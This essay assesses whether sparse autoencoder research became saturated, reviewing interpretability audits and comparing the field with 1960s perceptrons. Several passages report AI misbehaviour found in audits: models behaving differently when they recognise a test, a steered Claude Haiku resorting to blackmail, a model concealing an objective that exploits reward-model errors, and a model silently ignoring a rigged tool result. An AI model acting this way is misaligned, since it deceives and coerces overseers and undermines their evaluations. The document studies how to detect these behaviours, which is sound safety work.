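Wang's team reported making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. This was an impression, not a timed comparison, and one team member, Tom Dupré la Tour, had helped design the TopK SAE. Simpler methods also produced a similar result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews work in which separately finetuned models all shifted along nearly the same direction. But a direction alone doesn't describe what it represents, and the SAE pointed the team to texts about unsavoury characters, which gave them an explanation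 to test.

The test was also easier than a real audit, as the team acknowledged. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it at will, and were comparing two very similar models. They then ranked the latents again using only the finetuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone looking for an unknown problem could plausibly have read 100 descriptions and noticed them. Fixing the model didn't require an SAE, because finetuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

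Other researchers have since reused the method. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control model finetuned on harmless data about the same subject. In an invented example, finetuning on bad car advice raises a car latent by 0.5 and the toxic persona latent by 0.4. Without the control, the car latent ranks first, although it has nothing to do with misalignment. If finetuning on good car advice also raises the car latent by 0.5 but leaves the toxic persona latent unchanged, subtracting the control's changes leaves 0 for the car latent and 0.4 for the toxic persona latent.

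### Discovering concepts in text and biology

The OpenAI result fits a rule that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Position* for predicting where SAEs will help. SAEs had failed at tasks that start from a named concept and succeeded at tasks where the researcher was trying to find the concept.

The main example is generating hypotheses about text. A social scientist who wants to know why some news headlines get more clicks can use an SAE trained on headlines and check which of its latents predict clicks. These include latents for concepts such as protests, economic inequality, direct requests and cats. Researchers can use the same approach to look for concepts that separate Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress, where the latents include tax cuts for the wealthy and complaints about inaction. These concepts are "unknown" only in a limited sense. A researcher already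 knows what surprise is, but may not have known that it predicts clicks.

The rule explains the negative results well, but Peng and colleagues devised it after seeing those results, and one of them, Rajiv Movva, had led the study of headlines and speeches. The rule also has exceptions. They cite several positive results on known concepts, and DeepMind's team mentions a study in which SAE-based detectors of personal information seemed to beat other methods, though they lost on English-only data. SAEs also need to be compared with other methods of discovery. A language model could read a sample of headlines and suggest patterns, and Kantamneni's group had already shown that an ordinary probe can expose a hidden flaw in a dataset.

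In the natural sciences, researchers have trained SAEs on models of biological data, such as protein and DNA sequences. SAEs are in principle useful here because people can't read a protein sequence as they read ordinary text, and the model may have learned things that biologists don't know. Peng's team mentions this work only as an example of where SAEs can be applied. A latent that responds to a structure biologists already know is evidence that the SAE works, but a scientific return would require a latent that pointed them to something new, which they could then confirm by experiment. The evidence for returns in science is therefore much weaker than the evidence from OpenAI's study.

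### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, a direction from one pair of prompts did best at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. This is the best-known disappointment for sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes closer results than that summary suggests.

Anthropic tried 14 directions on 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Ten of the directions were SAE latents, with descriptions such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One of these was the difference between the model's activations on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and its activations on the same sentence announcing a real one.

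Without steering, the model said in over 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, but never in more than 8 or 9 of the scenarios, and mostly in 5 or fewer. Ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as the other SAE latents produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply caused by disturbing the model.

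With only 100 scenarios, a difference between 8 cases and 5 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also didn't match the strengths of the two kinds of direction. It gave all the SAE latents the same length but multiplied the prompt-pair directions by a common factor, which left their lengths unequal. In a separate test with longer conversations, one SAE latent and one prompt-pair direction stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. The audit is therefore poor evidence that SAE directions are worse than prompt-pair directions, but better evidence that they have no large advantage. That is still disappointing, because anyone can easily write the two sentences in a prompt pair.

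In the same audit, Anthropic also used SAEs to compare latents at different stages of training. Some latents related to fake content, fiction and AI safety had become more active in its misalignment tests, which suggested that the model was increasingly recognising tests internally. The comparison gave Anthropic four of the directions to try for suppressing this recognition, although SAEs weren't the best way to do that.

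Tim Hua, an outside researcher who was working on the same problem, notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic again used both SAE latents and prompt pairs in its next audit, of Claude Opus 4.5. Steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

### Making SAEs easier to use in audits

By 2026, Anthropic had a fairly settled method for using SAEs in audits. Its researchers looked for transcripts in which a model did something worrying and identified important latents active in them. They could then use these latents to monitor other transcripts or trace the cause of the behaviour. Two practical problems made this difficult.

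An SAE produces a separate list of active latents for every token. If 128 latents are active per token, a 500-token answer gives an auditor 64,000 activations to look through, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, dealt with this by averaging the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model:

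x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

They then trained an ordinary SAE on the average, x̄, which has the same dimension as each original activation. Details that change from word to word largely cancel out in x̄, while the topic and tone remain. The auditor has about 128 latents to read, however long the answer is.

The team tested this on activations from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it read a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a chatbot had incorrectly given 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's leading latents were about digits and arithmetic, whereas the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The researchers picked their examples by hand to show the contrast, but they also ran a broader comparison judged by a language model. The judge chose the turn-averaged latents as the more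 complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to use the latents to pick out a turn from ten, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often name specific words.

These tests compare one kind of SAE with another. A language model can also describe a turn by reading it, so turn-averaged SAEs will be valuable to auditors only if they reveal something that the text doesn't. Still, the improvement required only about an hour and a half of training on four graphics processors and no changes to the existing SAE code.

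Auditors also struggle to tell which latents matter. In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder latents that both seemed to be about the colour green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, and suppressing the other did nothing. The second was connected to later latents for colour codes in web pages, where green is a string of digits.

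Anthropic assembled ten groups of similar-looking latents, each with only one latent that would change the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each latent was most active, which researchers usually rely on to interpret latents. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later latents that each one feeds into. Anthropic had chosen the groups to be difficult, but the result suggests that auditors can easily pick the wrong latent.

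The difference can matter for safety. Several latents seemed to represent desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test when the researchers amplified it. That latent was connected to others about acting on desperation, while the rest were connected to latents about discussing it. Projects like this one and turn-averaging improve SAEs for a specific job, and Anthropic evidently still thought that work was worth funding.

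### How natural language autoencoders work

In the same month, Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic introduced a competing method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of as a list of latents. An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation h from one of its layers.
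2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted where one of the tokens would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the model's layers up to the one that h came from, reads z without seeing h or the original text. It outputs its best guess at the activation, ĥ.
4. Training changes both parts to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².

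An SAE minimises this same reconstruction error, but the information passes through a few active latents rather than a few hundred words.

The reconstructor is straightforward to train because it can learn from the difference between ĥ and h. The verbaliser is harder to train because a word is either in the description or not, so it can't be adjusted slightly to see whether the error falls. The team therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. Suppose the verbaliser writes three descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

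This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did start producing garbled text. To prevent this, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter introduction for general readers, says that the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstruction improved.

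The NLA's descriptions helped with real problems, such as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answering English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

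NLAs also detected awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but measured awareness fell when the team made the scenarios more realistic. It also changed as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims. For example, a description might name a Korean king whom the text doesn't mention, though the text is about his dynasty. The team therefore trusts general themes more than details, and gives more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. False claims are easy to catch when they are about the text, but not when they are about the model's internal reasoning. SAEs have less room for invention because their encoders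 do only a simple calculation on the activation.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the NLA on Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The turn-averaged SAE took about 6 processor-hours, though for a model a quarter of the size. Each NLA description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating 5 million tokens. The team considers this impractical for longer transcripts and for monitoring a whole training run, where SAEs or linear probes might still be practical.

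### The same audit with both tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two methods on the model from the auditing game. An investigating agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use different combinations of an NLA, an SAE and a search tool for the training data. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. The team trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

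Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it revealed individual symptoms but not what connected them.

The NLA's design gave it an advantage in this comparison. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents, while the SAE learned only from general text. The SAE's failure may therefore owe more to missing training data than to sparse dictionaries themselves, though auditors using NLAs would have the same advantage in practice, since they can copy the model they are investigating. NLAs from a later layer also failed to mention reward models, and NLAs didn't significantly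 increase the number of odd behaviours that the agents found. The evidence comes from one artificial model, in a test run by the inventors of NLAs.

Still, this is close to the kind of evidence that was missing in March 2025. Another method did better than SAEs on a discovery task, the kind of task where defenders of SAEs expected them to do well.

### Replacement or continuation

NLAs share much of the SAE agenda's aim, which was to find out what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method is different, with no dictionary and no sparsity penalty, so whether they replace the agenda depends on whether it is defined by its aim or its method. A complete list of features is no longer the goal, and NLAs don't show how a model computes anything.

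NLAs also came from a different line of research than SAEs. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that offers trained NLAs for several open models, traces them to earlier work that trained language models to answer questions about activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise discusses SAEs under feature extraction and puts methods that explain activations in words in a separate chapter.

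But NLA research has inherited at least one of the SAE agenda's problems. Reconstruction is again the easiest thing to measure but an imperfect guide to usefulness. On one test of whether the descriptions contained the right information, training raised the score for Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86%, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a LessWrong post, proposes natural language transcoders, which would describe what a group of layers does instead of what an activation contains. SAE researchers had similarly moved from SAEs to transcoders.

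The two methods can work together. In one test, the NLA was more useful for suggesting an explanation, and SAE latents were more useful for checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and ignored the tool. The researchers then confirmed this by tracing causes through SAE latents, including one for numbers ending in 91.

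Some SAE researchers also moved to other methods. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the 2025 study of SAE probes, is one of the three lead authors of the NLA paper. Dan Mossing, the contact author for OpenAI's work on the toxic persona, also joined Anthropic and is another of the paper's authors. Adam Karvonen, who led SAEBench, went on to work on models that answer questions about activations. These are only three people, and author lists don't show researchers who left the field. But all three moved to a neighbouring method where their experience was still useful, as we would expect if another method was taking over part of the agenda's question.

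### Which returns fell

This evidence suggests that the returns from using SAEs to act on a known concept were never high, so they could not have fallen far. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelled latents did better in 2026 than AxBench had suggested, but prompting still beat them. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, two sentences did at least as well as the latents.

SAEs kept producing useful discoveries for at least a year. OpenAI's study, which came after DeepMind's announcement, gave researchers a new explanation and a new early warning. In auditing, the relative return on SAEs fell in May 2026, when NLAs could find a root cause that an SAE missed. SAEs worked as well as before, but auditors could get more done in an hour with NLAs, at least on short transcripts. SAEs kept an advantage in cost or transparency for long transcripts, continuous monitoring and checking explanations.

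Improvements to SAEs had mixed results. Turn-averaging and better ways to choose latents required few resources and addressed problems that auditors had in practice. But there is still little evidence that better general-purpose dictionaries would have changed the outcome of any of these studies.

These results are hard to interpret because they came from the people who were still working on SAEs. When an agenda's most productive researchers leave, output per person falls even if everyone who stays is as productive as before, and an outsider could easily mistake this for saturation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 experienced researchers each produce 0.4 useful results a year and 80 newcomers each produce 0.1, for a total of 16, or 0.16 per person. If 15 of the experienced researchers leave, the remaining 85 people produce 10, or about 0.12 each, which is about a quarter less per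 person.

Nobody knows what the researchers who left SAE work would have found if they had stayed. DeepMind's team might have produced another advance like the Matryoshka SAE, or spent a year on dictionaries that nobody needed. Nor does anyone know what researchers would have found if they had worked on something else while SAEs were popular. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something like an NLA in 2023, when SAEs were becoming popular. If some of the researchers who designed SAE variants in 2024 had built it instead, auditors might have had NLAs two years earlier, or the project might have failed because the models of the time were too weak to describe their own activations.

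## How well the signs work together

No single sign was strong evidence that SAE research was saturated. Together they might be, but that depends on whether they appeared early enough to be useful and how much they repeat one another.

### When each sign appeared

The table gives the earliest date on which someone outside the leading teams could have noticed each sign in SAE research.

| Sign | Earliest visible | What it suggested then | Whether it held up |
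|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about whether the features are real | June 2024 (reconstruction error), January 2025 (random networks) | Dictionaries miss a lot, and readable latents prove little | Partly: the error persisted, but researchers reduced other flaws |
| Shrinking gains from new variants | July 2024 | Work on reconstruction was nearly exhausted | Yes for reconstruction, no for absorption |
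| Crowding | August 2024 | Too many people had settled on one method | Unclear: DeepMind agreed, but useful discoveries followed |
| Negative results on practical tasks | October 2024, with agreement by early 2025 | Simpler methods work better | Yes for known concepts, much less for discovery |
| A leading team moves away | March 2025 | Researchers could achieve more elsewhere | Mostly for general-purpose dictionaries, not at first for discovery |

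Most of the signs came before DeepMind's decision in March 2025. By then, an outsider could have seen the complaints about crowding, the shrinking gains and several of the negative results. The departures came with the decision or after it. The tests with nearly random dictionaries (February 2026), the language-steering benchmark (2026) and the first audit in which natural language autoencoders (NLAs) beat an SAE (May 2026) all came later. These results help us judge the decision, but nobody could have used them to predict it.

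The dates make prediction look easier than it was, because we now know which events to pick out. In October 2024, for example, one result on practical tasks was mixed and another slightly favoured SAEs. Someone who left SAE research in July 2024, when the gains from new variants shrank, would have missed both the Matryoshka design and OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona latent.

Work on SAEs also continued long after the last date in the table. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presented another variant in July. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used SAEs to study models that learn from their own output.

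### Multiplying the evidence

The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more probable the sign is if an agenda is saturated than if it is not. If the signs are independent, we can multiply their ratios:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × LR₄

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a funder gives an agenda a 25% chance of being saturated before looking at any signs. The odds are then 1 to 3. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise them to

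1/3 × 3⁴ = 27

which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. If all four signs echo a single source, only one of them counts. The odds are then 1/3 × 3 = 1, and the probability is 50%. With two independent sources it would be 75%, and with three, 90%. At 96% the funder might close the programme, while at 50% it would be better to pay for another experiment, and the list of signs is the same in both cases.

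Signs usually overlap in part, so we have to ask how much a new sign adds once we know about the earlier ones. Suppose negative results appear in 60% of saturated agendas and 20% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Once they have appeared, a leading team leaves in 50% of the saturated cases and 40% of the healthy ones, because leaders react to bad results whatever the cause. The departure then has a ratio of 50/40, or 1.25. If the probability of saturation starts at 25%, the two signs together raise it to 56%, compared with 75% if each had an independent ratio of 3.

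A missing sign is also evidence, though it is easy to forget when collecting warnings. In the same example, 40% of saturated agendas and 80% of healthy ones have no negative results, so finding none should halve the odds that an agenda is saturated.

For SAEs in March 2025, the likelihood ratios also depend on which part of the agenda we mean. The numbers below are guesses, again starting from a prior of 25%.

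| Sign | Building better general-purpose dictionaries | Using SAEs to discover unknown concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shrinking gains | 2 | 1 |
| Negative results on practical tasks | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepMind's move, given those results | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| All four multiplied | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Probability of saturation | 72% | 35% |

Crowding gets a low ratio because free dictionaries had made it much easier to enter the field. The negative results get a low ratio for discovery because nearly all the tests started from a concept someone had already named. DeepMind's move adds little because the team published most of its reasons. I left out doubts about whether the features are real because they are mainly evidence that the agenda's hypothesis is false.

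The percentages depend heavily on the guessed ratios. Doubling one of the ratios for general-purpose dictionaries would raise the 72% to 84%, and halving that ratio would lower the 72% to 57%. But the two columns would agree only if the guesses were quite different, so a single verdict on SAEs would probably have been wrong for one of the columns.

### How the signs fed one another

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind changed course partly because of negative results from parallel studies by other groups. An observer who counts those studies and then counts DeepMind's departure in full is therefore counting the studies twice.

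The departure then probably changed who entered the field. DeepMind's team had mentored many newcomers, and it now advised people to do much less work on reconstruction. Later studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues come more from distant fields. That timing is consistent with the departure having an effect, but nobody has asked newcomers why they chose or avoided SAEs, and cheaper tools would also have attracted people from those fields.

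Crowding, the negative results and the departure are also all connected to Gemma Scope, which made entry easier and supplied dictionaries for all four early negative studies. If those dictionaries were unusually bad at these tasks, that one flaw would have contributed to both the negative results and the departure. (The Llama results make this less likely.)

Even a negative result can lead to repetitive papers. The SAEBench team made the unlearning study's set-up one of its standard tests, so designers of later variants had another score to compete on. Smith's team thought this was a good use of a failure, and it may well be, but someone counting new variants would see more repetition as a result.

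One practical way to weigh the signs is to draw an arrow from each sign to any other it helped cause, and give full weight only to signs with no arrow pointing at them. For SAEs, the shrinking gains would keep most of their weight, because the designers measured them before the negative studies appeared. The negative results would count as perhaps two sources. The departure would count for little, especially if other teams were copying it, as in an informational cascade.

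### The warnings about neural networks

In the 1960s, neural networks showed many of the same signs. Yet nearly all of today's AI systems are neural networks.

The best-known early neural network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed with US Navy funding. It had one layer of adjustable connections and learned to sort inputs into classes. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field's crisis was well under way by the mid-1960s. In the popular account, the field collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that such machines were too limited.

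Researchers had known about the central limitation for years. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. We want it to fire when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive-or. It must stay silent when both are off, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. But then

w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

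so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and subtracts 2 from the total when it does. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with either one on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on, so the output is always right. But researchers lacked a reliable rule for training networks with adjustable connections in more than one layer. J. K. Hawkins explained this in a 1961 review, using the same function, and Rosenblatt included it in a list of 15 open problems in 1962.

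Other teams got stuck on the same problem. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University repeatedly failed to train several layers and moved to adaptive antennas and filters around 1965 or 1966. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and switched to robotics with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Its leader, Charles Rosen, remembered that it "was getting harder to do a little more each time", which describes a falling marginal return.

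Funders had similar doubts. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which had supported Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that any research programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years. Rosenblatt had lost most of his funding by the end of the 1960s, and he died in 1971.

Minsky and Papert then published a book proving that single-layer perceptrons couldn't efficiently do certain tasks, such as deciding whether a figure is connected. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers still took the book to show that the whole approach was worthless.

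AI in general was not shrinking. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Comparing neural networks with the wider field is usually a sensible precaution, but here it would have made an analyst even more confident that the problem lay with neural networks.

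The missing training rule became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation algorithm in *Nature*. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* explains that until then, networks had corrected errors only in their final layer. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, so training can adjust all of them.

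Researchers returned quickly to neural networks. Olazaran cites an estimate that the field grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in 1988 had 2,200. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how neural networks, after years of ridicule from symbolic AI researchers, achieved spectacular results in image recognition and translation from about 2010.

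### What could have told the cases apart

The warnings were partly right, since work on single-layer networks probably did have a low return in 1966, and a way of training several layers took another twenty years to catch on. Widrow did well by leaving, since other engineers used his group's learning rule in modems and telephone echo cancellers. The false alarm was the further conclusion that neural networks in general had little left to offer.

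The negative results were the most misleading sign, because they covered only the simplest networks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in 1970 that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as a temporary step, while Minsky and Papert treated it as the final design. The departures were misleading because Widrow had found better applications elsewhere. The decline in funding was misleading because growth in US science spending slowed from about 1965, and Congress later required military research to have a direct military use.

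Two facts known at the time pointed the other way. The field's main obstacle was specific, and a network without it could do far more, because researchers could set the weights for exclusive-or by hand. A specific obstacle isn't enough by itself, since almost every researcher whose funding is about to end can name one. Denicoff had often heard people ask for one more year and one more million dollars. The hand-set weights were better evidence because they proved that a solution existed, although they didn't show that anyone would soon find a way to train such networks.

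Olazaran's interviewees were speaking after the revival, when it was tempting to remember that they had always known what was missing, but publications from the time, in 1961 and 1962, support them. Olazaran argues that the controversy ended because one side had more allies, not because its evidence was better. That explanation may understate how discouraging it was that several capable groups had tried and failed to train more layers.

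As with neural networks, some people concluded from negative results on known concepts that SAEs were useless for everything. But SAEs have no equivalent of the hand-set weights, because nobody has shown that a correct dictionary exists for a real model. The closest is Choi and colleagues' success with sparse coding on artificial data, which may not resemble real activations.

### Why two cases can't give error rates

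People ask whether SAE research was saturated because Google DeepMind decided to deprioritise it. If the team had carried on, the same crowding and repeated variants would have attracted much less attention. The neural network case, by contrast, is well known because the field recovered. This comparison leaves out agendas that showed the signs and then either ended with little notice or kept going.

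Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 agendas are saturated, and that all the signs appear in 12 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. Then 20 agendas have all the signs, and 12 of them, or 60%, are saturated. Someone who studies only one of these agendas will conclude that the signs work if it is saturated and that they don't if it isn't. They can't calculate the 60% without knowing about the other 19.

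Acting on the signs can also cause the outcome they are supposed to predict. If experienced researchers leave an agenda because it looks saturated, it will produce fewer good results, and the forecast will seem correct. This may have happened to neural networks in the 1970s, when few people were left to work on the training problem, though no one knows whether more people would have solved it sooner.

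### A better test

A proper test would fix the signs in advance and score them across many agendas, including dull ones. Kang and colleagues did something like this for one sign, their diffusion index, in 28,504 biomedical subfields. They defined the outcome by a formula, so they couldn't choose cases that suited their theory. But they measured a collapse in citations rather than a fall in returns.

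For AI, the test could start from a past list of topics, such as the 223 that Khanbayov and Kurban studied as of 2022, with the broadest split into separate agendas. Assessors would score each sign using only documents that existed at the time. Ideally they wouldn't know what happened next, though this is hard to arrange for famous topics. Other reviewers would then take a random sample of each agenda's papers from the following three years and judge how many had changed someone's decision or beaten a simple baseline. They would compare the results with those of neighbouring agendas, adjusting for the effort involved.

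Estimating a sign's likelihood ratio precisely takes many agendas. Suppose that a fifth are saturated, and that a sign appears in 60% of the saturated ones and 20% of the rest. With 223 agendas, the 95% confidence interval for its likelihood ratio of 3 would run from about 2.1 to 4.4. With only 20, it would run from about 0.8 to 11, so the researchers couldn't be sure that the sign was more common in saturated agendas. Measuring how the signs depend on one another takes even more data, because four signs can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and only about 45 of the 223 agendas would be saturated.

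Funders could also measure the marginal return more directly. When two applicants for different agendas are about equally good and there is money for only one, a funder could choose between them by lottery. After enough lotteries, comparing what winners and losers produce would show how much funding one more person adds in each agenda. This would be slow, and research results are hard to score, but funders would not have to infer the return from signs.

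### A procedure for funders and researchers

The likelihood ratios will remain guesses until someone runs such a test, but a funder or researcher can still use the signs in a disciplined way.

1. Split the agenda by purpose. For SAEs, ask separately about building better dictionaries, acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. For each, write down what the same people would otherwise work on, because a return is only low by comparison.

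2. Every six months, record four things: how many people or labs have made a costly commitment to the agenda, how much the best new variant gained on a practical task, how the method did against well-tuned simple baselines, and which teams moved and why. A yearly check would be too slow, since SAEs went from "a mild improvement" to DeepMind's announcement in about eight months. Check again whenever a cheap new tool or a rival method appears.

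3. Before combining the signs, note which of them share authors, data or dictionaries, and which helped to cause others. Record good news and missing signs too.

4. If the answer is uncertain, run the cheapest experiment that could change the decision. For SAEs, a good candidate is a fairer version of the audit in which NLAs did better. Finetune the SAE on the audited model's own activations, to offset the NLA's head start, and use about ten models with different hidden problems that no training document describes. Give investigators with an SAE, with an NLA, and with only prompting and text search the same number of hours. Turn-averaged SAEs would keep the training cheap. A student can do something similar on a smaller scale by spending the first two weeks of a project on the simplest baseline.

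5. If the verdict is "saturated", send newcomers elsewhere but keep a few people on the main obstacle. A few researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s, when most funders had lost interest.

6. Decide in advance what would reverse the verdict. For discovery with SAEs, it could be that SAE investigators find the hidden problem in at least three of the ten models where both other groups fail, and that an independent team repeats this with different dictionaries. For neural networks in 1969, it would have been a general rule for training several layers, tested on problems that a single layer can't solve. Backpropagation would have met that condition in 1986.
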